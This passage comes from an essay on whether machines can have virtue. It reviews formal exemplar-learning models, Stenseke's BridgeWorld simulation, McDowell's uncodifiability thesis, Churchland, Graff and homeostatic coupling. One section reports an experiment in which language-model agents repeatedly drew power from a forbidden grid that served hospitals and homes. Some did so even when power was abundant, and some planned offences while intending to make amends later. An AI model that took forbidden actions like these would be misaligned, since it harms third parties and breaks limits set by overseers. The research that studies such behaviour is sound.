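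This answer keeps the theorem valid, but the theorem is then no longer about virtue, since a person can obey every law and still be spiteful. Even the law is harder to write down than Ashby suggests. His example of an ethical rule is Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being, though he would prefer it in a formal language. A surgeon cuts people open to heal them, and somebody has to judge whether that counts as injury. In Ashby's design, people supply the goals, the rules and their order by hand. He expects reliable ethical behaviour to emerge from the whole system, but the system would only be reliably following the rules it was given.

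### Targets from admired people

A machine might instead learn its rules by watching good people. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) tried to state exactly what such learning involves. They started from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory that people learn moral words by pointing to exemplars, the people they admire, and then studying what those people are like. She compares this to the way people can use the word "water" correctly by pointing to the stuff in rivers, without knowing its chemistry.

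Govindarajulu and his colleagues wrote this theory in a formal logic that can express what agents believe and when events happen. They first need a value for each action, so they assume a function that assigns a number to every state of the world at every moment. An action's value is the total for the states it starts minus the total for the states it ends, up to some chosen time. Suppose a sound fence is worth 2 a day and a broken one −1. Over five days, mending the fence is worth 5 × (2 − (−1)) = 15.

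The other definitions build on this value:

- A learner admires someone's action if the learner is pleased and believes that another agent did it and that its value is positive.
- An exemplar, for a given learner, is someone whose actions the learner has admired at least n times.
- A trait is a pairing of a kind of situation with a kind of action. An agent has the trait if it has performed that kind of action in at least m situations of that kind.
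- A learner acquires a trait by believing that an exemplar has it. From then on, the learner performs the action whenever the situation arises.
- A virtuous person is an exemplar for at least n agents, and a virtue is a trait that at least n virtuous people have.

The program generalises from a few cases by replacing whatever differs between them with a variable. If an exemplar is honest when talking with Jack and when talking with Jill, the program concludes that the exemplar is honest when talking with anyone. This method produces a rule that people can read, and it needs only two examples, whereas statistical learning usually needs a great many.

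The researchers tested the definitions in a small simulated market. One agent had a new item and an old item for sale and described both correctly. The researchers told the program that a second agent regarded the seller as an exemplar. The second agent learned a form of honesty from the seller and answered truthfully when asked about a different item. The program took 3.6 seconds to produce the answer.

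The definitions are precise enough that their faults are easy to find. Under them, a man who has told the truth on m occasions has the trait of truthfulness, even if he lied on a thousand others. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, the researchers' earlier version from the same year, avoids this by requiring the action in a large share of the situations where the agent had alternatives. But it also allows admiration only for actions without any bad consequences, so nobody could admire a dentist whose treatment hurts. The later version requires only that the consequences be good in total, so a learner could admire someone who ruined one person to benefit many others slightly.

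The formal version also relies too heavily on popularity. It counts a charming fraudster as virtuous if enough people wrongly believe that his actions do good, and it counts drinking coffee in the morning as a virtue if many virtuous people do it. Zagzebski can reply that admirers keep studying their exemplars and may change their minds, but the formal version has no step for discovering that their admiration was mistaken.

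The learned honesty also depends on the function that assigns values. The second agent acquired a disposition to state what it believes when stating it has positive value. This condition is sensible because it lets the agent keep quiet when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding. But the agent can tell the murderer from a customer only if someone has already assigned a low value to helping murderers. The researchers list the nature and source of these values as an open question. They put in the values, the exemplar and the vocabulary of situations by hand, and the agent learned one generalisation.

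Nobody wrote the rule for honesty in advance, but the program learned one that a person could read and follow. Such a rule may still fail in a case that its examples did not cover, so learning from examples does not by itself avoid McDowell's objection to codifying virtue.

### Targets from a reward

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) presents a model that relies less on exemplars. Stenseke argues that people disagree about who is exemplary and that defining virtues as the traits of virtuous people is circular, so he defines them by what they help an agent achieve. He represents eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for a flourishing life, as a numerical reward that the agent learns to increase.

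Stenseke's general design has six parts. An input network classifies the agent's situation and passes it to the relevant virtue network, such as the one for courage. That network selects an action, which the agent carries out. An outcome network then classifies what happened, and a reward system scores it against the agent's goals. A learning system, which he names after phronesis, adjusts the virtue network so that rewarded actions become more likely and punished ones less likely.

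He tested a much simpler version in BridgeWorld, a simulation with 100 agents. They live on a central island and cross a bridge each day to one of four other islands to look for food. Only one island has food, and its location changes every four days. An agent that finds food gains 1.25 units and eats 1, so a successful trip leaves a surplus of only 0.25 units. On each outward crossing, an agent has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the water, where it drowns unless another agent rescues it.

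Agents can help one another by saying where the food is, attempting a rescue or giving food to a beggar. The helper gets no immediate benefit but may need the same help later. If everyone refuses to help, more agents die. Stenseke calls this a tragedy of the commons, a situation in which individually sensible choices lead to a bad result for everyone.

Each agent has three numbers between −1 and +1, one each for honesty, generosity and courage. An agent with honesty above 0 tells the truth if it knows where the food is, and one with generosity above 0 shares its food. An agent tries to rescue another from drowning if its courage is higher than the strength of the current, a number the simulation draws between −1 and +1. A stronger current makes success less likely, and if the attempt fails, both agents drown.

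These rules almost guarantee that moderate courage will be best. If the simulation draws its numbers evenly, a rescue has a 50% chance of success when the current is at 0. One person dies if no one attempts a rescue. Two die if an attempt fails and none die if it succeeds, so an attempt saves lives on average only when it is more likely to succeed than fail, which happens when the current is below 0. The best level of courage for preventing immediate deaths is therefore 0, halfway between cowardice and recklessness. This result matches Aristotle's mean because of the scale Stenseke chose.

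Stenseke compared seven conditions. In the baseline, agents did not learn during their lives. When one died, a new agent took its place, usually with the average of two other agents' virtues and sometimes with random ones. In the other six conditions, agents also learned from a reward. Selfish agents were rewarded for protecting their own food and safety, a second group for earning praise from other agents and avoiding blame, and a third for meeting a mixture of selfish and selfless aims. He tested each of these groups with and without the ability to copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same goal. He ran each condition ten times for 1,000 simulated days. The table gives the average death rates on his scale.

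| Condition | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Change from no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.452 | 0.508 | – |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 0.257 | 24% higher |
| Selfish, with copying | 4.076 | 0.913 | 66% higher |
| Praise and blame | 2.218 | 0.042 | 10% lower |
| Praise and blame, with copying | 2.286 | 0.075 | 7% lower |
| Mixed aims | 1.843 | 0.033 | 25% lower |
| Mixed aims, with copying | 1.803 | 0.026 | 26% lower |

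Learning from praise and blame barely helped. The improvement was less than half the standard deviation of the baseline, so ten runs cannot rule out chance. Stenseke attributes the poor result partly to reckless self-sacrifice. Agents praised every rescuer as brave, however strong the current, and every gift of food, however hungry the giver. They could therefore teach one another to be more courageous or generous, but not when to stop. Real people call a hopeless rescue foolish, so the experiment is evidence against indiscriminate praise more than against praise in general.

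Copying made the selfish agents much worse and the agents with mixed aims slightly better, because it spread whatever behaviour was rewarded. This supports Stenseke's objection to relying on exemplars alone, since a selfish population most admires whoever is best at being selfish.

In the run that Stenseke plots, selection alone made the baseline agents, which had no reward, somewhat cowardly and stingy. They ended with an average courage of −0.45 and an average generosity of −0.28, because those who sacrificed themselves died and left fewer descendants.

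Stenseke concludes that his agents show moral character, learn from experience and pursue flourishing, though they do so only in a limited sense. Their levels of honesty, generosity and courage did emerge, and nobody could have predicted the death rates from the rules. But he chose the three virtues, the meaning of each number and the three kinds of reward by hand. He also decided which situation called for which virtue, so an agent never had to notice that a request for food was also a test of honesty. Recognising what a situation calls for is the core of practical wisdom, and this version has no working component that does this.

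He acknowledges most of these limits, including that virtues never conflict in BridgeWorld and that a low death rate doesn't measure justice or respect. He also denies that the design merely follows rules, arguing that a large network's behaviour is not rule-following even if each of its parts follows a rule. That may be true of his general design, but in BridgeWorld each virtue is a single threshold, which is a simple rule. A larger network might escape McDowell's objection, but only by making its reasons harder to inspect, and Ashby's transparency requirement forbids hiding ethical decisions inside neural networks.

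### Targets from simulated guilt

Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, offer a way around the problem of recognition. A builder no longer has to define an apology, because the model has processed many descriptions of apologies. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) used such models in *Survival at Any Cost?* to test whether a simulated bodily response to wrongdoing would improve behaviour.

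Their simulation places four copies of one model in a shared environment for 13 turns. Each copy needs 12.5 units of power to last to the end. It can draw from a shared battery, give power to another copy, or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid. Each copy is told that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it harms people. In the scarce setting, each copy starts with 10 units and the battery holds 10, so all four survive if each draws exactly 2.5. In the moderate and abundant settings, they start with 15 and 30 units, enough to survive without drawing anything.

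Mohammadi and Yavari first tested eleven models, which newer ones have since replaced. Under scarcity, the four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku used the grid 0.1 times per run on average, but only 45 per cent of the copies survived. Copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash used it 36 times under scarcity and almost 25 times even when power was abundant, so need does not explain their behaviour.

The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and another frequent offender, Qwen 2.5 72B, what they call an ethical self-regulation system. It keeps two numbers for each copy and names them after hormones. "Cortisol" stands for guilt and follows this equation:

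C(t+1) = max(0, C(t) − 1) + 10 × (1 if the agent used the grid, otherwise 0).

The guilt number cannot go above 10. It rises sharply when an agent uses the grid and falls by 1 each turn. "Endorphin", which stands for satisfaction, rises by 8 when an agent gives or receives power and by 5 when it is at the discussion table. When either number passes a threshold, the program adds a sentence to the text that the model receives. The sentence for guilt includes "I have an impulse to rectify my mistake." This leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas some developers change the model by training it on written descriptions of good character.

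In another condition, the program also stored a memory of each offence and the guilt that followed. For comparison, the researchers put similar statements about guilt and satisfaction into the instructions from the start, without any changing numbers. The table shows how many times the four copies together used the grid per run, averaged over ten runs.

| Model and setting | No system | Instructions only | Feedback | Feedback and memory |
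|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, scarce | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Gemini, moderate | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemini, abundant | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, scarce | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, moderate | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen, abundant | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Feedback greatly reduced offences compared with no system. Mohammadi and Yavari describe the biggest reduction as 54 per cent, but this is a fall of 54 percentage points in the rate of offences per turn. For Gemini under scarcity, the number of offences fell by more than three-quarters. Almost all of that effect came from guilt. Gemini's copies used the grid 33.1 times with only the satisfaction signal and 8.8 times with only the guilt signal.

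Feedback compares less favourably with instructions. Mohammadi and Yavari call instructions far less effective and cite Qwen under scarcity, where the gap is large. In the other five rows, feedback without memory did about as well as instructions or worse. When power was abundant, both models committed more offences with it than with instructions, though the difference for Qwen could be chance. This is probably because feedback control reacts only after an error, so the guilt signal cannot prevent an agent's first offence as an instruction can. When power is plentiful, preventing that first offence matters most.

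Memory improved the results in every row and led to fewer offences than instructions in all but one. But the researchers did not test instructions together with a plain record of past offences, so some of the benefit may come from the record rather than from simulated guilt.

Mohammadi and Yavari also argue that feedback produces better reasons. Agents with instructions alone sometimes planned to use the grid and make amends later, treating guilt as an acceptable consequence. The two report that this "transactional morality" never arose with feedback, because guilt came only after the act. Their logs contain clear examples of such planning, but the evidence that feedback prevents it is weaker. Under scarcity, agents with feedback still offended about twice each on average, and by the second offence an agent had already received the guilt message and could have expected another.

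The most interesting behaviour to emerge was repair, in which agents with feedback apologised, invited others to talk and sometimes gave away power. The researchers write that nobody had told the agents to do this. Nobody had specified an apology or a gift, but the added sentence did mention an impulse to put things right, and the model had learned the rest from human writing. The reported rise of more than 1,000 per cent in prosocial behaviour consists mostly of talk and invitations. In all six rows, agents with instructions alone gave away power more often than agents with feedback but no memory.

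The repair also went to the wrong people. One of Gemini's copies reasoned that it could make up for the harm by transferring power to the other agents, although the harm had fallen on hospitals and homes. The simulation offers no way to return power to the grid, so no agent could have compensated the victims even if the model had chosen to. The equation for guilt has no term for amends or for the people harmed. Guilt falls by 1 each turn whether the agent apologises or does nothing, and it would be the same whether the hospital had a spare generator or every patient died. In homeostatic coupling, a method for modelling empathy, another's condition would feed directly into the agent's own.

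## The view that good judgement cannot be written down as rules

A programmer could repair the guilt equation by adding terms for amends and for the people harmed. The new equation would then fail in another case, such as an agent that draws on the grid to keep a dying patient alive, and would need a third term. McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that such repairs never end. However carefully people write down what virtue requires, they will meet cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Philosophers call this the uncodifiability thesis. Several critics of virtuous machines rely on it, although McDowell was writing about people.

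### Virtue as a way of seeing

McDowell takes kindness as his example and argues in six steps:

1. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it, and acts because the situation requires it.
2. She must therefore be able to tell when it does. McDowell compares this ability to perception and, because it is reliable, counts what she learns through it as knowledge.
3. She needs no further motive, since someone who helped only to gain a good reputation would not be acting from kindness. The ability fully explains her kind acts, so it is the virtue.
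4. If rules could express what she knows, anyone could work out the kind act by combining a rule with plain facts about the situation.
5. No set of rules does this for any reasonably mature moral outlook.
6. So a kind person knows what to do because she sees situations in a certain way, and she could not replace this way of seeing with rules.

The first step in the argument is to exclude instinct. McDowell says that people call a lioness brave for defending her cubs only loosely, because she does not act for a reason. A kind person does act for a reason, though she need not think of her action as kind. She may think only that visiting her neighbour is "the thing to do".

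One objection to the third step is that two people can both notice a neighbour's distress, yet only one of them may help. If both see the same thing, virtue must include something besides seeing, such as a desire to help. McDowell follows Aristotle in replying that they do not quite see the same thing, because a competing desire clouds the view of the one who does not help. This reply is hard to test, since McDowell would treat any failure to act as a sign of clouded sight.

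McDowell supports this by distinguishing virtue from self-control. A self-controlled soldier feels the pull of running away, weighs it against his reasons to stay, and stays. A brave soldier does no such weighing because, as McDowell puts it, his reason to stay "silences" the danger, which gives him no reason to leave in that situation. By this standard, the timid woman in Ney's example, who jumps into the water despite her fear, is self-controlled rather than brave.

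A programmer could easily build silencing into a formula that adds up weighted reasons by including a switch that sets the weight of danger to zero. Without the switch, danger would always count for something, which silencing seems to rule out. The difficulty is knowing when to use the switch. McDowell grants in a note that the size of the risk affects whether courage requires facing it, so a brave person has to consider the danger to know when to disregard it. In his account, she first takes in everything that might matter and sees one fact as salient, meaning that it stands out as the one to act on, and then she acts on it.

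McDowell also argues that nobody can have one virtue alone. Suppose an examiner knows that a low mark will upset a student, but other students have a right to fair marking. An examiner who was merely gentle would raise the mark, which would be wrong. To be truly kind, he must also recognise when fairness matters more, and the same goes for every other virtue that might bear on a case. McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity. If he is right, Stenseke's agents, which had separate numbers for honesty, generosity and courage, lacked the single sensitivity that virtue requires.

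### Following a rule

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, that no set of rules is enough. McDowell gives the example of someone who misses a party to comfort a friend. Her concern for her friends and her knowledge that this friend is in trouble seem to explain what she did, but they would explain it equally well if she ought to have been somewhere else, perhaps with a sick child. To show that she acted well, one has to explain why she acted on this concern and not another. A ranking of concerns would explain that, but McDowell denies that anyone could draw one up in advance for every predicament.

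McDowell offers little direct evidence that good judgement cannot be written down as rules. He appeals to what an unprejudiced reader will find plausible, and to Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. Past failures to write a complete moral code are weak evidence, because people would also have failed if the correct code were very long. McDowell spends more effort attacking the main reason for thinking a code must exist, which is that rational people are consistent and it seems that nobody could be consistent without following a rule.

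His attack draws on an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000. He then writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Two formulas for the nth number fit his work up to 1000:

- f(n) = 2n
- g(n) = 2n if n is at most 500, and 1000 + 4(n − 500) if n is greater.

The first 500 numbers cannot show which formula the pupil had in mind. It doesn't help if he says "I'm adding 2", because he may understand those words in the deviant way too. The teacher could give him a further rule for interpreting "add 2", but he could misunderstand that as well.

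McDowell thinks teachers are right to be confident that their pupils will write 1002. In his view, this confidence rests on what Wittgenstein called a shared form of life, the common reactions and interests that make certain ways of going on seem natural to people. He denies that it rests on a mental mechanism that contains the rule, since all the evidence for such a mechanism also fits the deviant formula. McDowell quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who includes in this form of life a shared sense of humour and of what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. If even arithmetic depends on such things, moral judgement is not defective for depending on them too. Someone who runs out of arguments and can only say "Don't you see?" may still be right, and may still be using the word "cruel" consistently.

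This removes one reason for believing in a complete moral code, but it does not show that there is no such code. Arithmetic depends on a shared form of life, yet it has exact rules and calculators can carry it out. McDowell allows that a scientist who understood the pupil's physiology might have good grounds for predicting that he will not write 1004. He doubts only that such a prediction would capture the pupil's understanding. He also imagines someone who correctly writes 1002 and 1004 but feels detached from what he is doing, as if habit had taken over from reason. A machine that gave the right answer to every moral question might resemble this person. That possibility counts against the building and identity claims, but not against the modelling claim, which requires only that the answers match.

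### Whether moral concepts have a shape

Another argument that good judgement cannot be codified concerns what cruel or kind acts have in common. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's examples of cruelty, which include kicking a dog, mocking someone who is easily hurt, and carelessly leaving a person off a party's guest list. A doctor who takes fluid from a patient's spine also causes pain but is not being cruel. Little holds that nobody can say what the cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty. Philosophers who hold this view call moral concepts "shapeless". They accept that two acts alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally, but deny that a purely non-moral description would pick out all the cruel acts and no others.

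Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, argues that anyone who believes no principles determine which acts are right must accept shapelessness, the view that right acts share no non-moral property. If all right acts did share one, such as producing the most happiness, people could write that down as a principle.

The thesis seems to pose a direct problem for machine learning. An outsider who has no idea why people care about cruelty might see which acts they call cruel and try to predict whether they will call the next one cruel. If cruelty has no shape, she has no pattern to detect. A learning program that receives labelled examples seems to be in much the same position.

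Väyrynen gives reasons to doubt that the threat is serious. The modest version of the thesis is that no non-moral description is part of what "cruel" means. That leaves open whether someone could discover one, much as chemists discovered what all water has in common. The strong version is that no such description exists, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it. He also points out that "horse", "red" and "painful" are notoriously hard to define in other terms. Yet programs can learn to recognise horses in photographs, so a concept that is hard to define can still be learned from examples.

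Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that moral concepts must have a shape, meaning a pattern in the non-moral features of the things they apply to. They begin with the way people change their moral judgements when they learn new non-moral facts. Someone learns that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. She judges it right when she learns that it saved a life, and wrong again when she learns that it cost many more lives.

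Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument, as Tsu sets it out, is that people learn a concept by picking up a pattern. They think this best explains how people with finite minds, who meet only finitely many examples of a concept, can apply it to new cases. The pattern may be a long list of alternative features. Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities, as when chess resembles draughts in one way and draughts resembles tennis in another. Jackson and his colleagues reply that, even so, all games share the property of having at least one feature on the list. They add that if the acts people call right were a jumble, it would be incredible that people applied the word so consistently.

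Their opponents are particularists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the most defensible version of particularism is that good moral thinking does not depend on having a suitable set of principles, which are at best crutches. Tsu collects four particularist replies to the argument from learning:

- Jay Garfield argues that a pattern complicated enough to cover every case would be too complicated for people to learn. If it were simple, somebody should have been able to state it by now.
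- Jonathan Dancy draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to recognise penguins as birds than robins. This suggests that they learn what typical birds are like, not a feature that all birds share.
- John Horty holds that people learn defaults, such as "birds fly", along with the exceptions that defeat them.
- A reply based on McDowell's work locates the pattern in people's responses. Tsu describes an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes before his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see an act of filial piety where a foreigner sees only an odd dance, however often the foreigner watches.

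Tsu concludes that Jackson and his colleagues have not shown that moral concepts must have a shape. That seems right, but the particularists' replies don't show that moral judgement is beyond computation. A program can measure how closely a case resembles a typical one, and it can reason with defaults and exceptions. Even if the pattern lies in people's responses, those responses are part of the natural world, and a program might learn to predict them. The argument from learning supports a different conclusion from the one Jackson and his colleagues draw. A finite brain sorts new cases into right and wrong, so some finite process can do it, and if that process is computable, a program could do it too. It does not follow that anyone could write the process down as rules for people to use.

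Similarly, McDowell notes that children can judge new cases after hearing about only a few. He thinks it would be even more remarkable if they had guessed a hidden formula, and suggests instead that teaching refines their sense of which situations are alike. That description almost fits how a neural network learns.

### Virtues as skills in a network

The philosopher Churchland (1998) builds a theory of moral knowledge on that comparison. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit's activity is a number, so the activity of a thousand units is one point in a space with a thousand dimensions. During training, a separate program compares the network's answers with the right ones, and small changes to the connections reduce the error. Similar inputs gradually come to produce nearby points. Churchland describes a network that learned to recognise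 faces. Its space came to have one region for faces and another for everything else. The face region was divided into male and female, with a spot for each person the network could recognise.

A toy example with two dimensions shows how such a space sorts moral cases. Suppose a network represents a remark by how much it hurts and how badly the listener needs to hear it, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A typical cruel remark is at (8, 1) and a typical honest warning is at (6, 8). A new remark at (7, 6) is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1, from the cruel remark and √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, from the warning, so the network classifies it as a warning.

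A person could follow this calculation as a rule, because both dimensions have names. A trained network may use thousands of dimensions that nobody has named. Its moral judgements, like the sentencing network's predictions, would then be computable even though nobody could write them down as rules that a person could follow.

Churchland thinks human brains acquire moral concepts in roughly this way, and he calls virtues skills of social perception, reasoning and action. He explains moral conflict the same way. Someone who hears a trivial but hurtful slur about a friend may feel torn over whether to repeat it, because the situation is close to typical examples of both tact and honesty. In an argument, each side points out features that might lead the other to see the case as closer to a different typical example. McDowell likewise says that a skilful description can bring someone to see a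 case differently. But Churchland's map of moral space was a conjecture, and he had not trained a network to produce it.

Churchland's later paper *Rules* gives evidence that people can act well without consulting rules. After a stroke destroyed her ability to use or understand language, his relative Aunt Betty could no longer comprehend a rule, but she could still comfort a crying child and share out pastries fairly. Basketball players also act without consulting rules. A novice who had memorised 10,000 of them would lose the ball before finding the relevant one.

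These cases show that people need not recite rules to themselves, but people may still follow rules without being aware of them, just as most people speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar of their language. Churchland's chess example also complicates his case. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead for both players means examining almost a trillion sequences, and no human plays that way. Yet the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through moves very quickly, so a machine can match a human skill by quite different means. Deep Blue also benefited from chess having an exact definition of winning, which ethics lacks.

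That difference matters for learning too, because a network needs someone to mark its answers. If slaveholders marked them, it would learn their sense of when punishment was cruel. Churchland accepts that a theory of the brain would not be a theory of justice, which people would still have to work out by moral argument. His account also makes it hard to distinguish a virtuous person from a clever manipulator. The skills he lists include working out other people's interests and managing their behaviour, and a confidence trickster may excel at both.

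### Machines with the morals of a nice teenager

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue*, Groff and Symons accept part of Churchland's picture for the sake of argument. They grant that developers could train a machine on many praiseworthy decisions until it behaved well in most new situations. Adapting a remark of Hursthouse's, they say such a machine would have the morals of a "nice teenager", who means well and has good habits but does not always know what an unusual situation calls for. Groff and Symons argue that machines will never do better, because machines cannot have practical wisdom. They give one argument for this from metaphysics and another from how machine learning works.

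The metaphysical argument depends on what a power is. On one view, saying that something has a power just means that certain conditions always or usually lead it to respond in a certain way. Groff and Symons hold that powers are real capacities and that some of them do not produce such regular sequences. They think habits may look like regular sequences, but practical wisdom by definition does not. The only rule it fits is to "do what the phronimos would do", where the phronimos is the practically wise person. They argue that because a program does follow regular sequences, no program can have practical wisdom.

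This argument moves too quickly from one kind of regularity to another. A wise person's decisions may follow no pattern that anyone could state using terms like "promise" and "friend", even though every nerve cell in her brain behaves in a regular way. A network's moral classifications might likewise follow no such pattern, even though its calculations are regular. Groff and Symons could reply that a description of nerve cells leaves out her power to judge. But they also say that artefacts have powers, so a description of a network's calculations might leave out a power too. They need a reason to think that people can have the power to judge and networks cannot. No experiment could supply one, because they would deny practical wisdom even to a program that judged every case as well as a wise person.

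Groff and Symons's argument about machine learning, by contrast, leads to predictions that researchers can check. They expect trained systems to be able to weigh competing values only arbitrarily. In one of their examples, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day but gets a chance to see a band he has wanted to hear all his life. A sensible adult may forgive him for going, but they expect a machine to insist, like an adolescent, that a promise is a promise. They also think machines will tend to conform to whatever is normal in their training data.

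They support this with a regress argument. Suppose developers train a system on examples of respect for individuals and on examples of fairness, and then ask it to allocate scarce medical treatment. It would need a third set of examples to learn which principle should prevail, and perhaps a fourth to learn when to trust the third. But developers could instead train the system on whole cases in which good judges had already weighed respect against fairness, so that it learned the weighing too. The regress also applies to human wisdom, including accounts of wisdom as control over one's own strategies, since a wise person would seem to need a further ability to know how to rank her values. McDowell stops the regress by saying that a wise person simply sees what matters most. If a person can do that without a further rule, the regress alone doesn't show that a trained network can't.

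Groff and Symons report no experiment. Their main example of a trained system is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022 and trained to follow a list of rules. They say it could not choose between conflicting rules, but later models have long since surpassed it. A more revealing failure occurred in Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment, where a copy of Gemini rightly tried to make amends but chose the wrong people, much as a well-meaning teenager might. Still, one mistake by one older model is weak evidence of what learning systems can achieve.

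A better test would use conflicts absent from a model's training data and change one detail at a time. For example, a neighbour might offer to water the geraniums, or the plants might be the colleague's life's work. A wise judge's verdict should change with details like these and stay the same when only the names or the wording change. Researchers could put the same cases to experienced ethicists and ask readers to compare the answers without knowing who wrote them. But readers may prefer fluent advice to good advice, and if researchers score a model by its agreement with ethicists, the score cannot show that it is wiser than they are.

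### Trusting a judgement that nobody can write down

The philosopher Joris Graff (2024) focuses on how difficult it is to test such judgement. Graff asks whether a machine could reliably do the right thing, whatever its inner life, and argues that this requires "moral sensitivity", the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter and how.

Graff first considers machines that follow fixed rules of the form

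F1, …, Fn → A,

where each F is a type of morally relevant feature and A is an action. Imagine a care robot whose patient refuses his medicine. A rule might tell it to alert his family if his life is at risk. But whether it should do so depends on whether he can still make rational decisions, and on whether his family is overbearing. A programmer could add the condition that the family must be "appropriately concerned", but would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern in a tone of voice or in how often people visit.

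Following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, Graff traces this problem to the uniqueness of human relationships. Two friends have a history that nobody else shares, and a rule can refer only to features that could occur again. But uniqueness alone does not prove that rules must fail, since doctors use general rules to treat infections even though every patient's body is unique. Nussbaum needs the stronger claim that what is unique about a friendship often changes what one friend owes the other. That is plausible for friendship but less so for dealings between strangers.

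Graff therefore accepts a role for machines in some public decisions, such as allocating treatment after a disaster, where many countries already use checklists to keep the process impersonal. Other public decisions require discretion. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most had made innocent administrative errors. Some politicians and journalists said this happened partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to consider each case on its merits.

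Networks that learn from examples are more flexible. Graff mentions an early attempt from 2006, in which Marcello Guarini trained a network on moral cases using the intuitions of 60 college students. The network extended those intuitions to new cases with some accuracy. A network can therefore pick up part of a moral outlook from examples, though students' intuitions are a modest standard for wisdom. Graff concedes that a learning system could in principle do as well as good human beings, or better. The objection is that nobody could know this in advance. Image-recognition networks with excellent scores have mistaken a panda for a gibbon after changes to the image too small for people to notice. A network, like Wittgenstein's pupil, may match its teachers' answers on every example so far and then continue in a way they find absurd.

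People can surprise one another too, but Graff thinks that a shared form of life gives them better evidence than a score. They can listen to someone's reasons and tone of voice. If she makes a mistake, they can ask her to imagine being in the other person's position and see whether she recognises it. Graff says that nobody can do this with a neural network. That is true of a network that only sorts cases into right and wrong, but people can ask a language model for its reasons, object to them and ask it to consider someone else's point of view. Its answers may not reveal how it reached its verdict, though, and may merely resemble what a thoughtful person would write. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a listener who shares their upbringing and biology has more evidence for deciding when to believe them.

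One of Graff's examples shows what a network might fail to learn. A care robot learns from many examples to stop a patient from buying bread, because gluten makes him ill. When shops start selling gluten-free bread, the robot stops him from buying that too, because it has learned what the forbidden food looks like but not why it was forbidden. A human carer would understand that the aim was to keep him from harm. Graff attributes this understanding partly to empathy, the capacity to see a situation from another person's point of view, which people apply to moral examples before anyone teaches them a rule.

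## Empathy as coupled self-regulation

The human carer in Graff's example responds to what the patient needs, whereas the guilt equation ignores the people harmed. Homeostatic coupling addresses this omission by making one agent's condition part of another agent's self-regulation. When its partner is hungry, the agent moves away from its own set point, and feeding the partner brings the agent back. Programs built this way do help each other, but it is harder to say whether anything like concern motivates them.

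### Reward as relief

Like Stenseke's agents, a program that learns by reinforcement comes to favour actions that earn reward, and usually a programmer decides what earns it. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, reward depends on the agent's simulated body. The agent has a drive, D, which measures how far its internal state is from its set point. Its reward at each step is proportional to the fall in that drive:

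r(t+1) = β(D(t) − D(t+1)).

Here β is a positive constant that sets the scale. With β = 1, a meal that lowers the drive from 3 to 1 gives a reward of 2, and a later rise from 1 to 3 gives a reward of −2. An agent already at its set point gains nothing from the same meal.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked whether agents with only this motive would help one another. They based their simplest task on the primatologist Frans de Waal's experiments with brown capuchin monkeys, which shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it.

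In the simulated version, an agent called the Possessor has food and an agent called the Partner has none. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step a High agent has a 0.1 chance of dropping to Low, and a Low agent stays Low until it eats. The Possessor chooses between eating, which makes its own energy High, and passing the food, which makes the Partner's energy High. The Partner cannot act. A run ends early if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

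Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- None: the Possessor senses and regulates only its own energy.
- Cognitive empathy: it also sees the Partner's energy, but its drive is unchanged.
- Affective empathy: it cannot see the Partner's energy, but the Partner's drive adds to its own.
- Full empathy: it sees the Partner's energy and the Partner's drive adds to its own.

In the affective and full conditions, the Possessor's drive was

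D = D(self) + wD(partner), with w = 0.5.

Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see that the Partner was hungry, and their runs stayed short. With coupling, Possessors shared food and both agents usually stayed well fed. Possessors with affective empathy alone passed food very often, apparently because they could not tell when the Partner needed it. Those with full empathy were more likely to pass it when the Partner's energy was Low.

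The failure of cognitive empathy is not very surprising. Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always the best choice for a Possessor that regulates only itself, because it risks going hungry each time it passes the food. A Possessor that learned to share without coupling would have been a poor learner. The experiment therefore confirms that information about another's need does not change the behaviour of an agent whose goals give that need no weight. People may have other goals, such as keeping a promise, that give them a reason to act on the same information.

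### How strong the coupling has to be

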